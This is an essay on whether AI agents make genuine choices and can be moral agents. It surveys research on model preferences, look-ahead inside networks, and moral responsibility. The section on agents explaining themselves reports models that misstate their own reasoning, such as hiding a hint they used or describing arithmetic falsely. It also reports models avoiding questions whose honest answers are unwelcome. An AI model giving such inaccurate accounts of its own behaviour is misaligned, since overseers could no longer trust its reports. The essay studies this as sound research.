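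Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and say that a formal proof is still to come. They make a good case that every test needs a frame, but not that the choice of frame is arbitrary. Speed also depends on a reference frame, but the law measures it relative to the road because that is what matters to pedestrians. Similarly, if we want to know whom to ask when the clinic's records leak, we have a reason to draw the boundary around the AI agent rather than the whole building. Abel and colleagues suggest that we might choose the frames that best help us predict or explain, although they think it unclear which principles for choosing a frame we could defend.

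### Goals that come from staying alive

The answer would be better if some systems had a boundary and a goal of their own, whatever frame we used. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde hold that an agent's norms, the standards by which things go well or badly for it, come from keeping itself going. A bacterium that swims towards sugar is a simple example. If it swims the wrong way for long enough, it runs out of energy and dies, which is bad for the bacterium whether or not anybody is watching. It also builds and repairs its own membrane, so its boundary doesn't depend on how we describe it.

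A thermostat, by contrast, works as well in a room at 12 degrees as in one at 20, and if it breaks, someone else has to repair it. When the reversed heater freezes the house, this is bad for the people who live there but makes no difference to the thermostat. The biological view therefore explains why the thermostat's goal seems borrowed. This explanation doesn't depend on how complicated the thermostat is, since even the improved one that recognises shivering people and shops for fuel would have nothing at stake.

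It is harder to say how much a system must do to keep itself going. Suppose a thermostat's battery fails below 5 degrees, so the thermostat keeps itself running by heating the room. It now has something to lose, but it seems strange that changing the battery could turn a device into an agent. A candle flame also keeps itself going, by melting the wax that feeds it. We can exclude the flame by requiring a system to change what it does when its survival is at risk, but we still have to decide which changes count.

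The biologist Michael Levin has argued that even a memory can be an agent, because a traumatic memory can preserve itself in the brain despite the person's efforts to suppress it. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) discuss this view in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* and say that such a broad notion of agency can be useful in biology but is far from the kind people exercise when they deliberate.

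Staying alive is also a poor guide to what people want. Someone on hunger strike puts a goal ahead of her own survival, and the administrator's wish to protect patient records has little to do with staying alive. A defender could say that only a being that keeps itself going can have goals at all, even if it later acquires goals that conflict with its survival. That would rule out every chess program, however many moves ahead it looked, and it isn't obvious why a program that compares the results of its moves needs to keep itself going to choose one.

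### Asking for more than goals

Adlam and colleagues prefer a stricter definition, under which an agent must build a model of the world, use it to work out the likely consequences of different actions, and reliably perform the best one. In their example, someone is deciding whether to walk to work when there is an 80% chance of rain. Walking is worth −5 to her if it rains and +5 if it doesn't, so its expected value is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3, and she should take the bus if that is worth more. This is close to McCarthy's rule for choice, with probabilities added. The thermostat fails this test, as it failed McCarthy's rule. Adlam and colleagues acknowledge that a well-known AI textbook calls the thermostat a "simple reflex agent", and accept that different fields may need different concepts.

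Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, argues that an agent needs at least five elements: perception, intent, constraint, feedback, and a capacity to weigh what matters in the current situation. The thermostat perceives and responds to feedback, but it has only one target, so it never has to weigh anything. Ferreira contrasts feedback control with an assistant that receives a critical warning from work, a burst of messages about a school event, and an alert that its user hasn't moved for hours. The assistant has to decide which of these is worth an interruption now. Ferreira, who works at Wyrde AI, reports no experiments. The thermostat would fail this test only because his definition requires a capacity it lacks.

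Definitions like these depend on what happens inside a system, so they raise the same difficulty that McCarthy had with apes. Adlam and colleagues think this matters less as tasks get harder, because a lookup table that covered every combination of weather, bus delays and appointments would be too big to build. They also cite a proof by Jonathan Richens and colleagues (2025) that any system able to carry out long, goal-directed tasks in complex environments must in effect contain an accurate predictive model of its environment, however it was trained. In such cases behaviour alone would be good evidence that the system contains a model, though it wouldn't show that the system uses the model to compare its options. A thermostat's task is so simple that it needs no model.

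## Do current AI models make choices?

A language model writes one token at a time, each a word or part of a word. The network calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given the text so far. A simple rule called the sampler then picks one and adds it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text.

Suppose the clinic's AI agent has written "The best system for these servers is". The network gives "Birch" a probability of 60% and "Cedar" 30%, and the remaining 10% goes to other tokens. The sampler typically draws a token at random with roughly these odds, though it could always take the most probable one. Engineers adjust the odds with a setting called the temperature, *T*. The sampler raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. With *T* at 1, nothing changes. With *T* at 0.5, it squares the probabilities,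 which gives 0.36 for Birch and 0.09 for Cedar. If we ignore the other tokens, Birch's chance of being drawn rises from 67% to 80%.

A single draw is much like the scheduler running the task with the earliest deadline, even when the draw selects "Birch" over "Cedar" and so may seem to be the model's choice. The sampler works only with a list of numbers, and it would do the same whatever the tokens meant. Developers train models to make useful answers more probable, but each number is still the probability of a piece of text, not an estimate of how the servers would fare under each system. Most draws settle only minor details, such as whether a sentence begins with "But" or "However".

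The whole job is a better candidate for a choice. The agent reads the documentation and writes that Birch will get security updates until 2031, while Cedar's updates stop next year, which would leave patient records exposed. It then issues the command to install Birch. Everything the agent writes becomes part of the input for what it writes next, so the written comparison can affect the command. If it does, the agent has worked out what would follow from each option and acted on the comparison, as a choice machine does. The draws are then a bit like the administrator's finger movements when she types the same command. Suppose we ran the agent a hundred times with different random numbers, and it used different words each time. If it installed Birch in 98 runs, the random numbers would hardly matter to the decision, but they would matter a great deal if it installed Birch in 55 runs and Cedar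 in 45.

### Steady preferences, up to a point

An agent can't compare results unless it has some fairly steady way of ranking them. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for one in 23 language models. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", showed the models two at a time, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders. Then they gave each outcome *x* an average score μ<sub>x</sub> and a variance σ<sub>x</sub>², chosen so that this formula matched the answers as closely as possible:

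*P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))*

Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns the difference in scores into a probability. If one outcome has an average score of 1 and another has 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should pick the first about 84% of the time.

A single set of scores can't fit preferences that go in a circle, such as preferring a parrot to a kayak, a kayak to a horse, and a horse to a parrot. Coin tosses would produce a circle in one triple out of four, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular. For the largest models, Mazeika and colleagues found circles in less than 1% of triples. They also translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, changed the labels and placed the questions inside software logs. The rankings stayed much the same in the two models they tested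 this way, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Changing the temperature also had almost no effect on the average scores, so the preferences don't seem to come from the sampler.

Some of the preferences were alarming. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny this preference when asked directly.

The order of the options caused more trouble. When two outcomes were close, GPT-4o often answered "A" whichever outcome was A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues think this is how a model expresses indifference when it isn't allowed to say "neither". They found that treating "always A" as a tie made their scores fit the other answers much better. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) holds instead that a model that picks a different option when the order is swapped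 has no preference and is only reacting to the surface of the question. Some of the 30 models it covers picked the same option in both orders less than 10% of the time.

Position affects people's choices too. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. We don't conclude from this that these people never choose their clothes. If Birch and Cedar are equally secure, it doesn't matter much that the clinic's agent takes whichever comes first on its list. If Cedar has lost its security updates and the agent still takes it because it comes first, then its position on the list is determining the agent's selection, rather than the goal of protecting records.

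Steady answers to a fixed set of questions may also be easier to produce than steady values. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took some of the same outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. In the clinic's case, a ladder like this might run from one year of security updates to seven. They compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. If a model picks the system with four years of updates over a cheaper one half the time, it should pick the system with five years at least as often. Ajayi and colleagues counted how often a model's seven results never went down as the versions improved:

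| Model | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The largest model did worse than the middle one, which goes against the earlier finding that coherence grows with size. The test is strict, since one small dip anywhere in the seven results counts as a failure. If the seven results were all different and came in random order, they would pass only once in 5,040 tries, so even 25% is far above chance. But the test is also lenient, because a model that rejected every version of an outcome would have a flat line and pass. The improvement with reasoning is the most relevant result for the clinic's agent, which writes out its reasons before it acts.

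The surrounding task can also affect which preferences a model states. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model stated a preference between two countries while writing a news article, a Reddit post or a school essay. The kind of document shifted its stated preferences far more than rewording the instructions did. The model may only be adapting to its readers, as a person writing for a newspaper would, but the shift makes it harder to tell which answers express the model's own preference.

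In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared models' answers to general questions with their answers about particular cases. For example, they asked whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then what a driverless car should do if it could save five pedestrians by hitting one or two other people. Across their questions, the probability that GPT-4.1 followed a given principle differed by an average of 37 percentage points between the general question and the cases. Not all of this difference is inconsistency. One general question is whether people value looks over money in a partner, but in the matching case the model is told to choose between two women as Peter, whose preferences may differ from most people's.

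*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports that models' judgments depend on how a question is asked, and that people's do too. It would be useful to know whether models are less consistent than the people whose judgments they replace, which would require asking both the same questions.

### Picking a task and then having to do it

A model can state a preference without consequences, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out whatever they picked. In one experiment, models chose between doing a task and doing twice as much of it. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically or converting numbers to Roman numerals, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors or crossword clues. Models generally picked the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative tasks that required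 the same amount of writing. More capable models showed this pattern more strongly.

In another experiment, the models picked which of two questions to answer. They avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. They most preferred questions that Wang and colleagues had built from the models' own free writing, so that a good answer would resemble what a model writes when it can write anything. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite kinds of question was typically more than 600 points on the Elo scale used in chess. A 600-point gap means that the model would pick the favourite about 97% of the time.

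Anthropic has run similar tests on its models and included them in its system cards (published reports about the models) for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos. According to Wang and colleagues, these tests cover only how harmful, helpful, difficult and urgent a task is, and how much agency it involves.

Wang and colleagues say that many of these preferences aren't easy to explain by training, since no company gains from a model that avoids dull work. But their tedious tasks, unlike their creative ones, have answers that anyone can check. A model trained to avoid mistakes might prefer 80 temperature conversions to 160 because there are fewer to get wrong, even if it has no aversion to boredom. The researchers also found a strong bias towards one position in several models. Excluding the worst cases left only 14 of the 20 models in one analysis.

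If a model wants something, we might expect it to work harder to get it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this with seven models. The researchers first repeated the "A or B" questions and got scores that correctly predicted 94.4% of new answers. Then they had the models write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations, supposedly for a competition. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome, such as saving the lives of people from a certain country. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Three other language models judged the entries without knowing how the outcomes had been ranked.

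| What differed between the two entries | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| Prize the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to make an effort, against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist", against "You are a skilled essayist" (or translator, and so on) | 61.2% |
| Harmful prize, against no prize | 40.5% |

Offering the models a prize they preferred made no detectable difference to the quality of their work. Asking them to make an effort did improve it, so the models had room to do better and the judges could detect the improvement. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a model's coherent answers to "A or B" questions aren't evidence that its preferences will motivate it in other situations.

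This is a serious problem for the idea that models have wants that guide what they do. It isn't conclusive, since a conscientious translator might work equally hard whichever charity got the prize money, even if she preferred one of them. But her preference would probably affect what she did in other situations, such as when she donated her own money. For models, the evidence from other situations is mixed. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses models' answers to questions to predict what they will do in the last round of a game, when there are no later rounds to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would end up with.

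Models seem more reliable at pursuing goals that somebody gives them. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) measured how far models use their abilities towards a given goal. A model's score was fairly consistent across tasks, and encouragement changed it only moderately. The clinic told its agent to keep the records safe, so the agent doesn't need to care about patients itself to compare Birch and Cedar by that standard.

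### Looking ahead inside the network

An agent's written comparison might not affect what it does, so researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether it compares anything.

John McCarthy thought a program would have to look ahead to play a whole game of chess successfully. Leela Chess Zero normally searches through many positions, but its neural network can also propose a move without that search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network alone. In positions with one clearly best line of play, they could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy. When they disturbed the activity for the squares where later moves would land, the network often got its next move wrong. So in at least some positions, the network works out part of what will follow before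 it proposes a move, even without the search.

A year later, Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reported a similar finding in a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers gave the model the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model had written any of the second line, parts of the network associated with "rabbit" and "habit" were already active, and it went on to write a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead. When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green". Although the model produces one token at a time, it represented possible final words in advance and wrote the line to end in one of them.

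This looks like planning, with two candidates available before the model started. It doesn't show that the model considered how good each finished line would be and chose the better one. To do that, the network would also need a way to measure how good an option is.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, may have found an internal representation of preference in Google's Gemma-3-27B. They had the model choose between pairs of tasks and used its choices to work out a preference score for each task. At each step, the model holds its intermediate results as a long list of numbers. They found a weighted sum of these numbers that predicted the scores of new tasks well, with a correlation of 0.87. The sum also changed when the model's preferences changed. For example, it rose for tasks about cheese when they told the model that it adored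 cheese.

A number that predicts a choice need not cause it, so the researchers also changed the model's internal numbers directly. Raising this quantity for one task and lowering it for the other could move the model's chance of picking the first task from about 1% to about 99%. Changes of the same size in a random direction had no effect. This comes close to List's idea of a difference-making cause.

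This result still doesn't show that the model meets McCarthy's rule. Gilg and colleagues measured how the model rated the *task*, and someone can rate a task highly without working out what would happen if she did it. In the chess and poetry experiments, a network represented something that was still to come, and in this one the model rated its options. Neither kind of experiment shows a network predicting the results of several actions, rating those results and acting on the best, all in one decision. An AI agent may not need to do all of this in a single pass through its network, because it can write down the results it expects and read them back.

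There is also some doubt about whose preferences these are. When Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to play an evil character, the same internal quantity was higher for harmful tasks than for harmless ones, the reverse of its usual ranking. They looked for a fixed set of preferences underneath the different characters and found no clear sign of one. So if the clinic's agent chooses Birch, the chooser may be a character the network is playing, and the same network could play another character with different priorities.

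### When the agent explains itself

After the patient records leak, the clinic could ask the agent why it installed Birch and would probably get a fluent answer, but the answer might not be true.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, found a way to check such answers in medical diagnosis. They gave models a patient's details and asked for the probability that the patient had a certain disease. Separately, they asked for a decision: ill, not ill, or defer. From many such cases, they could work out how bad the model treated a missed illness as being, compared with a false alarm. If we leave out deferring, a consistent decision-maker should say "ill" whenever

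*probability of illness > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed illness)*

Suppose a model outputs "ill" whenever a patient's probability of being ill is above 20%. That threshold treats missing an illness as four times as bad as a false alarm, since 1 / (1 + 4) is 0.2. If the model also outputs a statement that missing an illness is *ten* times as bad, the threshold should be about 9%. For a patient with a 15% chance of being ill, the model would not output "ill", even though the rule it described requires it.

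Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout. The models' decisions were fairly consistent with their own probability estimates, so they behaved somewhat as if they had goals. But all of them had trouble describing the trade-off that best explained their decisions and adopting a different one when told to. A hospital couldn't rely on such a model to follow an instruction to treat a missed illness as ten times as bad as a false alarm.

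An earlier Anthropic paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), tested the reasoning that models write before they answer. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers also traced how the model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the school method of carrying the one.

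The shoppers who favoured the stockings on the right also gave bad explanations, since none of them mentioned position when Nisbett and Wilson asked for their reasons. An agent can therefore make a choice and still explain it falsely. This makes its own account weak evidence that it acted on a comparison, even when the account describes the comparison well.

Engineers can get better evidence by changing the comparison. Since the clinic's agent writes down its reasoning and then reads it back, they could stop it just before the installation, edit the notes to say that Birch has lost its updates and Cedar has not, and let it continue. They would have to change the documentation to match, or the agent might notice the discrepancy. If it then installs Cedar, the comparison probably determines what it installs, and the decision has a good claim to be a choice by McCarthy's standard. If it still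 installs Birch, the notes did not affect the decision. The same agent might pass this test on one decision and fail it on the next, so a single model may make choices in some cases and not in others.

### Free will, degrees of agency, or neither

The philosopher Frank Martela (2025) argues that "generative agents utilizing large language models have functional free will". One of his examples is Voyager, a program built on GPT-4 that plays the game Minecraft. It sets itself tasks, such as finding iron, and works out how to do them. Martela applies List's three conditions, arguing that we can't make sense of Voyager's behavior without crediting it with goals, options and control. He distinguishes this functional free will from a physical kind. List objects that the distinction makes the functional kind sound inferior, because he thinks free will exists only at the level of agents. List also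 doesn't claim that current systems have free will.

Martela's view would be hard to defend if a much simpler explanation accounted for an agent's behaviour equally well. The order effects may suggest one. If "it takes the first acceptable item on the list" predicted the clinic agent's installations as well as "it wants to keep the records safe", we wouldn't need to mention a goal. Zhou and Ackerman's result also counts against his view if the goals he has in mind are the preferences that models report. It counts less against it if they are the goals that people give models, since models respond clearly to instructions.

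Other philosophers ask instead what kind of agency a system has, and how much. Patrick Butlin, who worked with Gilg on the Gemma experiments, has focused on reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes an output more likely if it has led to rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency*, he argues that systems trained this way can meet the conditions for a minimal kind of agency. Those that also use a model of their surroundings to search ahead can do something we could reasonably call acting for reasons. This matches the distinction between the table of stored moves and the program that searches. For language models, much depends on whether the look-ahead that researchers found in chess and poetry also occurs when an agent decides what to do. If engineers could remove an agent's predictions about each option without changing what it did, it would not be acting for reasons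 in Butlin's sense, though it might still be a minimal agent.

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Leonard Dung proposes a profile with five dimensions: how goal-directed a system is, how autonomous it is, how directly it can affect the world, how far ahead it can plan, and whether it can act for reasons. The clinic's agent would rate higher than a chatbot on affecting the world, because it can install software, even if both use the same language model. No single experiment could refute such a profile, but it would be of little use if a system's ratings changed whenever somebody reworded the task, because the ratings would then reflect the prompt more than the system. The finding that preferences shift between a news article and a Reddit post gives some reason to worry about this.

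Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, conclude that language models are not autonomous agents, and call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks". They apply the biological conditions that Barandiaran helped to develop. Unlike a bacterium, a language model is not a product of its own activity. It doesn't generate its own norms or goals, and it is only partly the source of its interactions, since somebody usually has to write to it first. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, reach a similar conclusion, partly because, they argue, AI systems only pursue objectives that people programmed into them and can't critically revise their own values.

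Wang and colleagues' results make this last argument harder to accept as it stands. In a third experiment, models chose between work tasks from different industries, and real estate was among the least popular, though nobody seems to have programmed the models to avoid it. Formosa and colleagues could reply that a quirk of training is no more the model's own than an instruction is. They also describe language models as fixed by their training and unable to adapt to new situations. This describes the finished network more accurately than it describes an agent that reads a security notice halfway through a job and changes its plan.

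Better planning, steadier preferences and honest explanations would not change Barandiaran and Almendros's position, because none of them gives a language model anything to lose. A system whose continued existence depended on its own activity, and whose goals came from that dependence, would count against their position. An AI agent that had to earn money to pay for its own computing, and would stop running if it failed, would come closer to being such a system. They could still point out that people built its servers and repair them, whereas a bacterium has to make its own membrane.

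## What does a moral agent need besides the ability to choose?

Suppose the clinic's AI agent acts on its written comparison, and so makes a choice by McCarthy's standard. We still don't know whether it makes sense to blame the agent if a stranger later gets into the patient records. Nobody blames a chess program for taking a child's queen, even though it chooses its moves.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computing, most accounts of moral responsibility share three conditions. The person must have helped to cause the outcome, been able to know and consider what her action might lead to, and been free to act one way or another. A choice machine that causes harm meets the first condition and partly meets the second, because it works out consequences. But the only consequences it works out may be losing a knight in chess or saving some money. Philosophers disagree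 about what else it needs to be a moral agent. Some require no mental states, others require knowledge of right and wrong, and others require feelings.

### Moral agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, set the bar very low. They look for three features in an agent:

- *Interactivity*: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- *Autonomy*: it can change its state without a stimulus.
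- *Adaptability*: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

If such an agent can also do good or evil, it is a moral agent. It doesn't need free will, mental states or responsibility.

An ordinary thermostat is only interactive. Suppose we add a clock, so that it turns itself down at night, and a routine that learns how long the house takes to warm up and adjusts when the heating starts. It now seems to have all three features. If it keeps a frail man warm on a freezing morning, it does some good, so it seems to be a moral agent. Even the boot loader comes close to having all three features. It responds to a key press, and it starts the default system if nobody presses a key. If its owner sets it to start the last saved entry, what it does also depends on what somebody picked earlier.

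As with the self-correcting thermostat, whether the boot loader has changed its rule or followed one fixed rule all along depends on how we describe it. Floridi and Sanders accept this, and hold that a system is an agent only at a "level of abstraction", meaning a chosen set of features to observe. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* uses the same idea to argue against them that an agent run by an unmodifiable table is not a moral agent at the designer's level.

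Floridi and Sanders also describe a moral "threshold" that separates good conduct from bad. It doesn't determine whether a system is a moral agent. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any of them violates it. Suppose the clinic decides that no known security hole may stay open for more than seven days. An agent that closes three holes after two, five and six days is good, and one that closes them after two, five and nine days is evil, but both are moral agents. This standard is harsh, since an administrator who missed the deadline once in forty years would also be evil.

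Floridi and Sanders don't require a moral agent to have a mind, because they separate accountability from responsibility. An agent is *accountable* for a good or bad action if it is the source of that action. To be *responsible*, it also needs the right intentional states. They compare artificial agents to dogs. If a dog ruins the neighbour's furniture, we can identify it as the culprit and correct it without holding it morally responsible. They think this distinction helps when software is so complex that nobody can work out which person is at fault. The clinic could modify or delete its agent without first settling who was to blame.

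Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, objects that if we can identify someone as a moral agent, we must also be able to evaluate her as responsible for what she does. I think the dispute is partly about what "moral agent" means. We need to find the source of a harm and stop it, and Floridi and Sanders offer a way to do so, but we treat a leaking boiler in much the same way. When we ask the administrator what she was thinking, we usually want more than to prevent another leak. Brey (2014) proposes treating artefacts as "moral factors" instead of moral agents. The term lets us say that they matter morally without suggesting that we could blame them.

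### Acting for reasons of one's own

*Computer systems* (Johnson, 2006) starts from a more traditional list of five conditions. The agent has an internal state made up of beliefs, desires and an intention to act. It acts outwardly, the internal state causes the action, the action has an effect, and the effect falls on someone who can be helped or harmed. Johnson grants that computers plausibly meet the last four. Much simpler devices seem to meet them too. When a thermostat in a care home turns on the heating, a state inside it starts the boiler, the rooms warm up, and the residents are better off.

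So Johnson's argument depends mostly on the first condition. She denies that computers have mental states, and she particularly emphasizes the intention to act because she thinks it comes from the agent's freedom. She imagines that John shoots Mary. Jack has the same beliefs and desires about Mary and also has a gun at hand, but he doesn't shoot. The difference is that John formed an intention to act and Jack did not. Johnson admits that this freedom is "somewhat mysterious", but she thinks morality would make no sense without it.

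Some computer systems may also be non-deterministic. Johnson replies that we can't know whether they are non-deterministic in the way that people are. That may be right, but it doesn't support her conclusion that computers can *never* be moral agents. If we can't tell whether a computer has the relevant kind of freedom, we can't conclude that it lacks it. Her example also has the same problem as the boot loader with a speck of radium. If nothing about John explains why he shot and Jack didn't, it is hard to see why we should blame him for the difference.

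We could also understand intentions more modestly, as plans that an agent has settled on. If the clinic's agent picks Birch on Monday and leaves itself a note to install it on Friday, the note serves much the same function as an intention does for the administrator.

Powers wrote papers with Johnson but later came to disagree with her. In *On the Moral Agency of Computers* (2013), he thinks we should return to the philosophy of action and ask what happens inside the computer when it acts. He defines a moral agent as one that acts from its own reasons and thereby helps or harms a moral patient. If Smith wants Jones dead and hits him over the head, he acts for a reason. If he trips while carrying something heavy and hits Jones by accident, he doesn't, though he may have been careless. Similarly, a machine might kill Jones because it represents him as being in a certain place and as someone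 to be killed, or because a power surge flips switches that the software doesn't control. Powers thinks we would be tempted to call the machine a moral agent only in the first case.

Powers then has to explain what makes a reason the machine's own. Searle thought a computer's states mean something only to people. Powers thinks some could be *internal*, meaning that they mean something to the computer and cause what it does. We won't find a reason by examining a computer's circuits, but he points out that we won't find one by examining a brain either. A neuroscientist might learn a lot from a scan of a man's brain, but the man would still explain what he did by what he believed and wanted. Powers says he can think of no evidence that a computer's internal states are not meaningful to it, but he needs evidence that they are. Engineers can edit the agent's notes to show that its states cause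 its actions, but this doesn't show that the states mean anything to the agent.

Powers's definition is also too broad. The cat that attacks the fledgling acts on its own hunger and harms a creature that can suffer, so it would count as a moral agent. Powers says small children are not moral agents because they lack the necessary rational capability, so he seems to need a further condition. Daniel Dennett suggested the ability to reflect on one's own mental states. He thought we could hold a computer responsible if it had this ability, as the fictional HAL 9000 does in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The cat presumably can't ask itself whether it ought to want the fledgling, so this condition would exclude it.

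### Knowing right from wrong

Reflection may not be enough, since someone could think hard about his desires without ever considering whether they were wrong. The philosopher Kenneth Himma reports that people generally take two capacities to be necessary and together sufficient for moral agency. One is the capacity to choose freely. If somebody injects a man with a drug that makes him helplessly angry, the man has not freely chosen what he does next. The other is knowledge of right and wrong, which Himma divides into four abilities:

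1. understanding concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible"
2. grasping basic principles, such as the one against deliberately harming people who have done nothing to warrant it
3. noticing which facts make a principle relevant
4. applying the principle correctly to clear cases.

The chess program has none of these four abilities, however far it looks ahead, but the administrator has them all. She knows that exposing people's secrets is wrong, notices that Cedar no longer gets security updates, and concludes that she shouldn't install it.

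The clinic's agent could write out the same steps. But when Gu and colleagues tested language models, the models' answers about general principles often didn't match their answers about particular cases. People can also pass an ethics exam and then ignore ethics at work. So we need to ask whether an agent's knowledge of right and wrong affects what it does.

### Responding to reasons

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza built an account of responsibility around this question in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. They argue that a person is responsible for an action only if the process that produced it was responsive to reasons. (It must also be her own, which raises the matter of who shaped it.) To find out whether it was responsive, we imagine the same process at work in situations where the reasons are different. They set two standards:

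- *Receptivity*: the process would recognise reasons to do otherwise, including some moral ones, in a pattern that makes sense.
- *Reactivity*: there is at least one possible situation in which the process would lead her to do otherwise because she had good reason to.

An agent that would turn down a system with three known security holes but accept the same system with four fails the first standard. The second standard is much weaker. If a man sees that he ought to repay a loan and spends the money anyway, we blame him for not acting on a reason he recognised. If he could not see why anyone should repay a loan, he would have a better excuse.

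This account helps with the case of a driver who runs a red light out of habit. She didn't compare any consequences, but the same habit would probably have made her brake for a fire engine. If she had been having a seizure, nothing on the road would have changed what she did.

A thermostat does badly on this account, because it would turn on the heating as usual even if gas had leaked into the boiler room and a spark could blow up the house. The boot loader that reads a note about the backup responds to one kind of reason, as long as its owner writes the note in the right place. We could test the clinic's agent by changing the facts while leaving the agent unchanged. In one case it might learn that Birch's maker sells patient data, and in another that an alarm in the maternity ward works only with Cedar. If it switches to Cedar in both cases, but not when Birch gets a new logo, it responds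 to at least some moral reasons.

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) divides this responsiveness into three parts, which can fail separately. Suppose Aleks can take a quick route home and injure a bystander, or take a slow route and hurt nobody. He has to notice that the injury matters morally, count it as a reason against the quick route, and then take the slow one. Someone who struggles to read faces might know that pain is a reason to stop but not notice that a person is in pain. The models that Yamin and colleagues tested on medical diagnosis had trouble with the last step when told to weigh missed illnesses differently.

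Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, relies on conversation instead. He imagines asking a household robot why it hasn't done the dishes, and it answers that its joints are rusting and its mechanic has advised it to avoid water until it gets a rustproof coating. Hooker thinks an owner who can routinely deal with the robot like this can rationally regard it as an agent, even if the owner could also predict its behaviour from its program. Agency in this sense doesn't require feelings. But a fluent explanation may be false, so the owner should test it by applying the coating and seeing whether the robot then does the dishes.

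### What grasping adds to tracking

An agent might *track* moral reasons, changing its actions when the reasons change, without *grasping* why they matter. Véliz thinks an algorithm can't get beyond tracking. If a robot sees someone struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it, she says, the person's struggle is an instruction to the robot, not a reason, and instructions are at best stand-ins for reasons. A programmer who doesn't want a robot to make people suffer might tell it not to make them cry, but then it couldn't vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccinations, but sooner or later the robot would meet a case that no exception covered.

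Suppose two AI agents guard a clinic's records. One follows a rule never to send a record outside the building. The other also considers the reason for the rule, which is that people can lose their jobs or friends when others learn about their illnesses. An ambulance crew asks whether an unconscious patient is allergic to penicillin. The first agent refuses to answer, and the second sends the one line the crew needs.

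The second agent grasps the reason in that it can work out what follows in a case nobody planned for. Semler takes a list of such abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of why it is wrong and give one in her own words. She can also infer the verdict from the reason, supply the reason when given the verdict, and do both in similar cases.

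If grasping means this, it makes an agent much better at tracking, and we can test for it with unfamiliar cases, as McCarthy proposed to do with the ape and the baffles. Véliz's example shows that a short list of rules is a poor substitute for understanding, but not every machine is limited to such a list. A language model, for example, doesn't get its answers by checking exceptions that a programmer wrote down.

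Motives may seem to be another difference. Véliz quotes the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, who holds that people deserve praise for doing the right thing only if they did it for the reasons that make it right. The clinic's agent might protect the records only because the clinic told it to, but we could test this by telling it to sell them. Véliz describes algorithms that find customers for expensive, low-quality colleges by looking in the poorest postcodes for people who have clicked on ads for payday loans. Those algorithms can't question their task or quit. An AI agent that refused to sell the records and gave a good reason would behave differently, though we would still have to ask whether the refusal was its own or its developers'.

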